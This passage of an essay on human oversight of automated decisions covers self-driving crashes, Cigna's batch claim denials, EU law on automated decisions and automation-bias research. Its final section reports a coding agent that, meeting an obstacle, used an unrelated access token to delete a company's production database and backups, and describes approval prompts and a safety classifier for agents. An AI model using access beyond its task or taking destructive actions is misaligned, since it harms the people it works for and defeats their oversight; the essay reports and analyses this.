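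She contrasts this with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians who operated it largely escaped blame. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose. By then investigators had traced them to the software, and the technicians could not have seen the fault.

The Tempe crash resembles the first case in several ways. Within days, news sites were showing footage of Vasquez looking down, and the police chief had said that Uber was probably not at fault. Uber's design also relied on her to act when its software had run out of time, much as the autopilot rules relied on the pilots. Only Vasquez received a criminal penalty.

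Elish defines the moral crumple zone by the operator's limited control, but Vasquez had more control than the pilots did. Uber had trained her to watch for jaywalkers and forbidden her to use a phone, and she could have taken over at any moment by touching the brake. The website Visual Expert, run by a specialist in accident analysis, rejects this reasoning, arguing that the NTSB contradicts its own account of how badly people supervise self-driving cars when it concludes that Vasquez caused the crash. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect anybody in her position to respond instantly.

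These objections are weaker because Vasquez was looking at a phone or tablet for a third of the trip, and an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react. They would be decisive if she had been watching the road and reacted late, since Mackworth's experiments show that effort is not enough to keep people attentive. The concept describes how blame was distributed better than it describes her conduct. She was at fault, but she also bore some of the punishment that belonged to the people who decided that one bored person was an adequate safety system. Early publicity cannot fully explain that outcome, since prosecutors charged her ten months after the NTSB published its criticisms of Uber.

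### What the Tesla jury did differently

A similar crash in Florida led to a different division of blame. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot can steer and keep its distance from other cars, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

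In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible, as Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports. The jury ordered Tesla to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. A civil jury can divide fault by percentage, so it could hold McGee mainly responsible and still make Tesla pay. Arizona's prosecutors instead had to decide separately whether to charge Vasquez and whether to charge Uber.

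The judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The two sides disagree about why McGee was not watching. Tesla argues that his recklessness caused the crash and that no defect in the car did, according to Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026). The victims' side says he had been misled about how safe Autopilot was, as Curley reports in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (2026). Their argument implies that a manufacturer that encourages too much trust in its system is partly responsible for the inattention that follows. Under Tesla's argument, the driver's distraction would mean that the design did not cause the harm, even though distraction is the most predictable way for such a design to fail.

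Others object mainly to the punishment. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that a company cannot deserve a $200 million penalty for an accident that the jury blamed mostly on the driver. A party with a smaller share of the fault can still have behaved badly enough to punish, but the jury's division of blame does make the size of the award harder to defend. Business groups support Tesla in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. Applied to the $42.6 million in compensation Tesla owes, that limit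 would cut its bill from about $243 million to about $170 million. In November 2026, Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict.

### Britain's answer is to stop asking the driver to watch

In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 changes the legal position of the person in the driver's seat. The government must authorise a car before it counts as self-driving, and the car must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it, ready to intervene immediately. This condition excludes arrangements like Uber's and Tesla's, in which safety depends on a person watching. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible to the regulator for how the car drives.

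If the car still needs someone who can take over, that person is the "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, the user-in-charge cannot be prosecuted for offences arising from how it drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. He or she is still responsible for things such as insurance and the car's condition, and must stay fit to drive.

The company faces fines, orders to correct faults and the loss of its authorisation, but it does not simply inherit the driver's criminal liability. It commits a crime if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds relevant facts, and the crime is more serious if somebody dies or is seriously injured as a result. Victims can claim compensation from the car's insurer under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The 2024 Act also makes it an offence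 to market a car in a way that is likely to mislead people into thinking it can drive itself, which resembles the complaint about Autopilot in the Florida case.

The car begins handing back control with a "transition demand". It must give a warning that the user can perceive and allow enough time to prepare. It must keep driving safely during this period and be able to deal safely with a user who does not respond. When the period ends, the user loses their immunity and is legally a driver again.

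The Act does not fix the period in seconds, and a short one would recreate the moral crumple zone at the moment of handover. International rules for automated lane-keeping systems give the driver at least 10 seconds before the car starts to stop itself. That is well over the average in the pooled studies but less than the slowest of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers needed. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so no court has yet tested how these rules divide the blame.

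### Cars with nobody to watch them

The strongest evidence against relying on human supervisors comes from driverless taxis. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, compares its cars' crashes with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. It reported that over 127 million miles without anyone at the wheel, up to September 2025, its cars had about 90 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, and about 80 per cent fewer involving any injury.

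Waymo's own staff calculate these figures, but outsiders can check the crashes because US regulators require companies to report them. A peer-reviewed version by Waymo's Kristofer Kusano and colleagues (2025) covered 56.7 million miles. It found 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had, but there were so few that the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 39 to 99 per cent. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re instead used insurance claims, which do not depend on police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, it found 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers would have had.

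The comparison has limits. Waymo operates in a few mostly warm cities, and in this period its cars drove mainly on city streets. Its benchmark is the average driver, which includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars without automatic brakes. Its advantage over a sober, attentive driver in a new car would be smaller, and Britain's Act sets that kind of standard, safety at least equal to that of a "careful and competent" human driver. There is also too little data to conclude much about deaths. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.3 per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than two deaths over the distance Waymo covered.

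Injury statistics can also miss dangerous behaviour. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. Waymo's results do not apply to every company. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of a report to federal regulators and later paid a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024.

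Even with these limits, the evidence is hard to reconcile with the idea that a car is safer because a person is watching it. Waymo used human safety drivers while it developed its system, and its cars can still get advice from remote staff, who do not drive them. But nobody now has to notice a rare failure and correct it within seconds. The software has to handle emergencies itself, within a mapped area that Waymo chose in advance, and it can usually stop when it cannot continue. Cruise's taxi was right to stop but should not have pulled over afterwards, which shows that even this fallback needs care.

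## Human sign-off on mass decisions in insurance and credit

Waymo could remove the driver once its software could handle emergencies alone, but an American health insurer that automates its refusals usually has to keep a doctor, because many state laws and the insurer's own policies require a doctor to judge whether a treatment was medically necessary. The doctor is a human in the loop, since no refusal takes effect without a signature, but it is much less clear how closely the doctor must review each case before signing.

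In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal records of Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 payment requests and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

### How Cigna's doctors signed refusals in batches

Cigna calls the system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". For certain routine tests and treatments, Cigna lists the diagnoses that justify them. Software compares the codes on a bill with the list and pays if they match. If they do not, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said that fifty took ten seconds. According to the records, one director refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022.

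At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals took 100 hours of doctors' time. Five minutes each would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 80 doctors working full time for the two months. Cigna could have hired them, but former executives said that processing a refusal the ordinary way could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests.

For that reason Cigna had previously paid many small claims without checking them. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. Its staff estimated that the software would refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that Cigna had been paying, and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 for each refusal. Switching from paying claims without checking to refusing them without checking shifts the cost of mistakes from the insurer to the patient.

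Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received a $350 bill after Cigna refused to cover a vitamin D test that had confirmed a deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though only a test could have shown one. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test. Few patients go that far, and Cigna estimated that 5 per cent would appeal.

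Cigna (2023) called the coverage inaccurate. It said PxDx applied to about 50 cheap procedures, the software ran only after treatment and so denied nobody care, and the refusals made up less than 1 per cent of all its claims. On its website, Cigna adds that the software automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims it checks, doctors can resubmit a refused bill with a corrected code, and the savings go to employers and other clients.

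These figures are evidence against the charge that PxDx denies most of the claims it processes, but they do not show how many denials were wrong. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the congressional committee that questioned Cigna, cited a different process, advance approval of treatment, in which about 80 per cent of the denials in question had been overturned. According to ProPublica, she wrote that similar rates for PxDx would mean that patients were paying for care their insurance should cover. Nobody has published the share of PxDx denials that are overturned.

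### What the California court has decided

Patients sued Cigna in 2023. Their insurance documents promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was necessary, and Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors operated the software. In the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd held that the promise, read plainly, does not let an algorithm decide while a doctor merely "pushes the button", and that Cigna's reading failed even under the legal standard most generous to the company. He let the patients pursue their claim that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members, and let some of them pursue an unfair competition claim.

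The ruling has limits. Drozd dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. He also dismissed three of the six plaintiffs after Cigna said that PxDx had not processed their claims. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* describes this as a wider obstacle, since patients can seldom prove that software handled their case. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) notes that a judge at this stage decides only whether a claim is plausible.

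The facts remain in dispute. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says that its directors considered the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal.

In August 2026 another plaintiff left the case under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving two. By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. Under the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which needed the judge's approval, the patients would have until 29 October to ask to represent everyone affected, and both sides would file written arguments on that request until March 2027. The previous schedule had set the trial for November 2027.

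Drozd's reasoning depends on what Cigna promised, so an insurer could avoid it by promising less. California closed part of that gap with a law that took effect in January 2025. It bars AI tools from refusing care as medically unnecessary and requires a licensed clinician to consider the patient's medical history and individual circumstances, which a doctor who sees only billing codes cannot do.

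### When a human signature takes a decision outside Article 22

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. People do not have to invoke this right for it to apply, and the law firm A&O Shearman reads the case law as establishing a prohibition in principle on such decisions.

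GDPR.eu's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* lists three exceptions to the prohibition. A company may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. According to Advisera's *Article 22*, automated decisions may be based on sensitive data, including health data, only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest, and only with suitable safeguards.

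Whether a doctor's 1.2-second signature matters depends on the word "solely". The Irish Data Protection Commission's guide *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* describes processing as automated when it happens "without human intervention". Read literally, that would let a company escape the rule with one click, but the EU's data protection authorities rejected this reading in guidelines they adopted in 2018. Under the guidelines, a company cannot fabricate human involvement, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Signing fifty refusals in ten seconds would almost certainly fail this test.

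A company can also have its own staff sign off on decisions while a separate firm runs the automation. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay a debt and sells the score to banks. After a lender refused a woman credit, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms and said that the lenders made the decisions. Her complaint reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, which ruled on it in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case.

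The CJEU held that producing a credit score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal scholarship site, shows that this depended heavily on the German court's finding that an insufficient score led to refusal in almost all cases. The CJEU also considered what would happen if only the lender's decision counted. The agency could treat its score as mere preparation, which would let companies circumvent Article 22 and leave a gap in legal protection, according to the passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The customer would be entitled to an explanation only from the bank, which does not know how the agency calculated the score.

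The judgment permits credit scoring under certain conditions, according to the CJEU's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023). The National Law Review reports that the CJEU left a German court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception. The CJEU did not define "strongly", so a bank that refuses 99 per cent of people with low scores is clearly covered, but a bank that refuses 70 per cent may not be, even though its staff might be following the score in most of those cases. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet in Austria, the CJEU ruled that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach their result. People who ask for this explanation have something specific to contest.

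### What Article 14 of the AI Act asks of an overseer

Article 14 of the AI Act regulates human oversight of systems the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness and systems that set prices or assess risk in life and health insurance. The list does not mention the handling of private insurance claims. The Act's definition of AI is also not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, which is all that Cigna's code matching does, as the company describes it. A European PxDx would therefore probably fall outside Article 14, though not outside the GDPR.

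The first three paragraphs give providers a general duty to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider builds them into the system or specifies them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

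Article 14(4) then lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- **Clause (a), understanding.** They must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor it for faults and unexpected results. A loan officer would need to know, for example, that a model performs badly on applicants with short credit histories.
- **Clause (b), automation bias.** They must be able to remain aware of this bias. The Act names it explicitly, which is rare in legislation.
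- **Clause (c), interpretation.** They must be able to interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever tools are available.
- **Clause (d), disregarding the output.** They must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular case, or to override or reverse its result.

Clause (e) adds the power to stop the system. Paragraph 5 applies to systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Elsewhere, the Act does not set a number of reviewers, a minimum time for each case or a share of errors that reviewers must catch.

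Most of these duties fall on the provider, who does not control the overseer's working day. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority and to support them. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the focus on providers neglects the workplace as a cause of automation bias, and that an awareness duty will be hard to enforce. An inspector can check that a loan officer was trained, but can hardly check whether the officer was aware of the bias when signing off a decision.

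The EU's duties for high-risk AI do not bind anyone yet. A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Whether reviewers correct bad advice

Article 14 relies on overseers noticing errors if they have the right information and powers. In the most relevant experiment on credit, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) from the European Commission's research centre, Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues asked 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany to make lending or hiring decisions with advice from an AI system. Some received advice from a system that discriminated and others from one programmed to be fair. The professionals could override the advice, as clause (d) requires, but they were as likely to follow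 the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In later interviews, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

Training does not reliably solve the problem either. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from a chatbot. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for the others, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The trial was small and used written cases, but the doctors already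 had the kind of training that clause (b) seems to call for.

Experienced people are somewhat better at catching wrong AI suggestions. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of the images correctly when the suggested rating was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent.

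Overriding algorithms more often does not by itself improve decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied American judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations on pretrial release. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than chance. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (Crafa and Scantamburlo, 2025) summarises research in which people sometimes rely too much on automated advice and sometimes distrust advice that is better than their own judgement.

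The broadest evidence comes from *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. On this evidence, human review is most useful where the software is weak, and a reviewer who improves decisions today may make them worse after the next upgrade. But these are averages for accuracy, and a reviewer who slightly lowers the average may still be worth having if they prevent the worst mistakes.

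Human review has also worked outside the laboratory. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child abuse see a computer-generated risk score and decide whether to investigate. For a time a technical fault produced wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 per cent gap between the investigation rates for reports about Black and white children, and that the staff's decisions reduced it to 9 per cent.

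The call staff had spoken to the caller and could read the family's records, so they had information that the score did not contain. They also had time to think about each case. According to ProPublica, Cigna's doctors saw no patient records, so they would have had no basis for contradicting the software even if they had taken longer.

### Green's case against oversight duties

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, thinks laws requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies from around the world. Some, like Article 22, restrict decisions made solely by machine. Others require that a person be free to depart from the machine's advice, or that the person's involvement be "meaningful".

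He starts from evidence that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask of them. A government agency can still answer doubts about an unreliable algorithm by saying that a person makes the final decision, so the policy makes it easier to adopt tools the agency could not otherwise defend. When one of these tools causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved the result, making that official a "moral crumple zone".

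Some experimental evidence suggests that human oversight makes algorithms more acceptable without making them better. In *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024), Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova let people choose between recommendations from an algorithm and equally accurate ones from a person. About 66 per cent chose the algorithm, and the share rose by 7 percentage points if they could adjust the recommendations. These adjustments made the final decisions worse, and participants were least likely to correct the least accurate recommendations.

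Cigna is a private company, but its defence in court resembles what Green describes, since it pointed to the doctors' signatures as proof that it had kept its promise. However, although ProPublica named individual doctors, the patients blamed the company and sued it. Green's first step is also too strong as a general claim. The Allegheny staff did catch errors, and the pooled experiments suggest that people can add something where they know more than the machine. His argument does establish that a law shouldn't presume such benefits.

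### Testing whether the check works

Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to show that using one is appropriate and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review and approve the plan. Defenders of oversight accept much of this. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so appointing an overseer is not enough. They distinguish three increasingly demanding aims: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and having the person and the system produce better results together than either could alone. An insurer that wants only error detection should measure how many of the system's errors its doctors detect.

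Companies also have a commercial reason to measure human oversight. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an executive at the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight accounted for 70 to 75 per cent of the variable cost of running one bank's AI customer-service agent. He wants banks to record whether each human checkpoint catches serious problems, changes decisions or only adds delay. His company sells to such banks, and cutting costs is an obvious motive for removing checkpoints. But he accepts that some should remain for accountability, even if the reviewer rarely intervenes.

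How often reviewers overrule the software is the simplest measure of their scrutiny, but it is ambiguous. If Cigna's doctors approved 99.9 per cent of proposed refusals, either the software was nearly always right or the doctors weren't looking. Airports deal with the same problem by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real luggage and recording whether the screener reacts. An insurer could similarly add claims it knows to be valid to the proposed refusals. If it added 200 in a month and the doctors caught 10, they would be catching about 5 per cent of such errors, though with that sample the true figure probably lies between 3 and 9 per cent. Managers could also use the test to compare the share of errors doctors catch when they spend a minute on each claim with the share they catch in 1.2 seconds.

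Such a test can only reveal what the insurer already considers a mistake. In van Terheyden's case the software applied Cigna's rule correctly, and the second doctor, who looked at his records, applied the same rule and reached the same result. The rule itself was at fault, because it required proof of a deficiency before Cigna would pay for the medical test that could provide that proof. The refusal was overturned only by a reviewer who did not work for Cigna. A regulator could send outside reviewers a random sample of refusals, including ones that patients never appealed.

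## Approving the actions of coding agents

On 25 April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, reported that a coding agent had taken about nine seconds to delete the company's production database, which held its live data. PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. Coding agents are AI agents that write software and run commands on a developer's behalf. This one ran in the code editor Cursor and used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

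According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when a login credential failed to match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion required an access token, a kind of password for programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS used the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also be used to delete production storage. Railway's system did not require confirmation. It also kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so the same command erased them.

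Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports that Crane blamed both the agent and Railway's infrastructure, and wrote of "systemic failures". TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* points to PocketOS's set-up, which let the agent reach live infrastructure instead of working strictly in a test environment. But The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* reports that PocketOS had not realised the token allowed this. Crane asked the agent to explain itself and published the reply as a written confession. The Verge advises caution about details from the chatbot's own account.

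The disruption at PocketOS lasted more than 30 hours, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*. The company eventually got its data back. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) credits Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, with helping to restore it within an hour of joining the public discussion.

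The damage here came mostly from the agent's adaptability. Knight's router could only repeat an old routine, whereas this agent met an obstacle, looked for a way around it and found a token that nobody had meant to give it. Its speed also mattered, because nobody could step in once it had sent the command. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) warns that small mistakes can cascade because agents move fast and act across many systems at once. But this was a single command, and a person would have had time to refuse it if a program had requested approval. A token that worked only for web domains would have prevented the deletion without anyone having to refuse it.

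### How people use approval prompts

Before they act, coding agents can show an approval prompt that displays the proposed command and waits for the user to accept or reject it. When Anthropic published *Auto mode for Claude Code* in March 2026, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for approval by default before every file change and every shell command (an instruction to the computer's operating system).

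Users accept nearly all of these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the share at 93 per cent and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put it at 97 per cent. Like the approval rate of Cigna's doctors, this number is ambiguous, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks. People do push back on decisions they understand and care about, and a plan in ordinary language is easier to judge than a line of code.

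Anthropic tested whether users were reading the prompts by planting errors, as airports do with luggage screeners. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

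The decline resembles the vigilance decrement, but fatigue cannot be the main explanation, since the testers missed five out of six dangerous commands even when they were fresh. Mackworth's subjects, whose only task was to watch for a signal, missed about one in six in their first half hour. The testers were trying to finish a coding task, and the prompts delayed them. They may also have been less careful than developers who could lose their own data, because they were working in an environment set up for the study. Anthropic paid for the study and used it to justify a change to its product.

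Many users avoid some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered anything run through a programming language such as Python, which in practice permits almost any action. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

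Anthropic responded by handing most approvals to software. In "auto mode", a separate classifier automatically checks the agent's actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands from the experiment. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's subscription plans in August, and in October the company announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

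Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, and in 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and those who approved by hand may have been doing riskier work. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm.

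If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This leaves people with the hardest decisions, as Bainbridge warned. But people who see two prompts a day may read them more carefully than people who see two hundred, though Anthropic's experiment did not test whether they do.

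Besides approving an agent's commands, people can audit its work afterwards, monitor it in real time or steer it, a distinction made by Passi and Singh. Experienced users appear to rely more on the last two. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of an Anthropic study, shows that users with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted Claude Code in 5 per cent of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9 per cent. The share of sessions that users fully auto-approved also grew with experience, from about 20 per cent among new users, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

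Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action (being "in the loop") to watching and stepping in (being "on the loop"). The Decoder is less impressed and concludes that experienced users do not intervene much more often. The figures alone can't show whether they intervene at the right moments. An interruption may correct the style of some code or stop a disaster, and experienced users may interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks. To stop the action at PocketOS, a user on the loop would have had to notice the agent searching for a token, because it was too late once the agent had run the command.

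### Twice as many changes and less review

When the work is finished, a developer submits the change as a pull request, a proposal to add it to the shared code, and colleagues traditionally read it before one of them merges it. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 per cent more pull requests, so removing approval prompts gives reviewers more to read.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured how human code review changes as output grows. The study covered a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company provided records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 but took no part in the analysis.

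The company reached its target only in the tenth month. Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, the monthly average rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. Only part of that increase is clearly due to AI. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI tools, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month. They estimated that AI raised output to about 1.46 times its earlier level. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start. The company set no limit on spending on AI tools, and He et al. regard their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

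The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. By the end, the company attributed about 90 per cent of pull requests to AI.

Reviewers could not keep up. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times the baseline and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company closed the gap mainly with automated review:

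| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Silent approval by a person | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

Because the total grew so much, people commented on roughly two thirds more pull requests, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month while approving twice as many without comment, which suggests that the extra work was mostly clicking, with hardly any reading.

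Despite this, the usual warning signs did not appear. The share of pull requests that developers merged changed little, from 91 to 85 per cent. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Developers also did not file an unusual number of bug fixes in the one or two weeks after merging an AI-written change.

These figures are somewhat reassuring, because developers should have had to undo more changes if weaker review had let through many more faulty ones. The records also cover ten months after the company announced its target. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly.

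Developers revert a change only when they notice a fault, and they are likely to notice fewer faults when they read less of the code. The revert rate can therefore stay flat even if the number of faults doubles. If 4 of every 100 merged changes are faulty and developers notice and undo half of them, they revert 2. If 8 are faulty and developers notice and undo only a quarter, they still revert 2.

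The merge rate is even weaker evidence, because a more lenient reviewer will merge more. He and colleagues add that the company may have labelled safer changes as AI-written, and that neither measure captures service failures or code that becomes harder to maintain. In their data, bug-fix pull requests per developer grew to 2.6 times their earlier number while all pull requests grew to 1.8 times. This is a reason for some concern, although they could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

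The evidence from other projects is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source software, found that most pull requests written by people working with AI were closed without any explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations and found that the share of pull requests with a human review was typically about 8 percentage points lower when there were signs of AI use. The gap disappeared after the study adjusted for how much each contributor submitted. Review rates were far lower for a group the study calls "fleet operators", falling below 30 per cent by one count and to 40 per cent by another. This group's rate was already only about 50 per cent at the start of 2024, before agents were in use, so AI explains only part of the shortfall.

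Reviewers do not always approve AI's work without question. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied received more comments on average than those written by people, though developers also merged them faster. At the company He and colleagues studied, pull requests written by AI received about 9 per cent more human comments than others of similar size and took about 20 per cent longer from the first human review to merging. Reviewers there still caught problems or asked questions when they looked at the work, but they looked at a smaller share of it.

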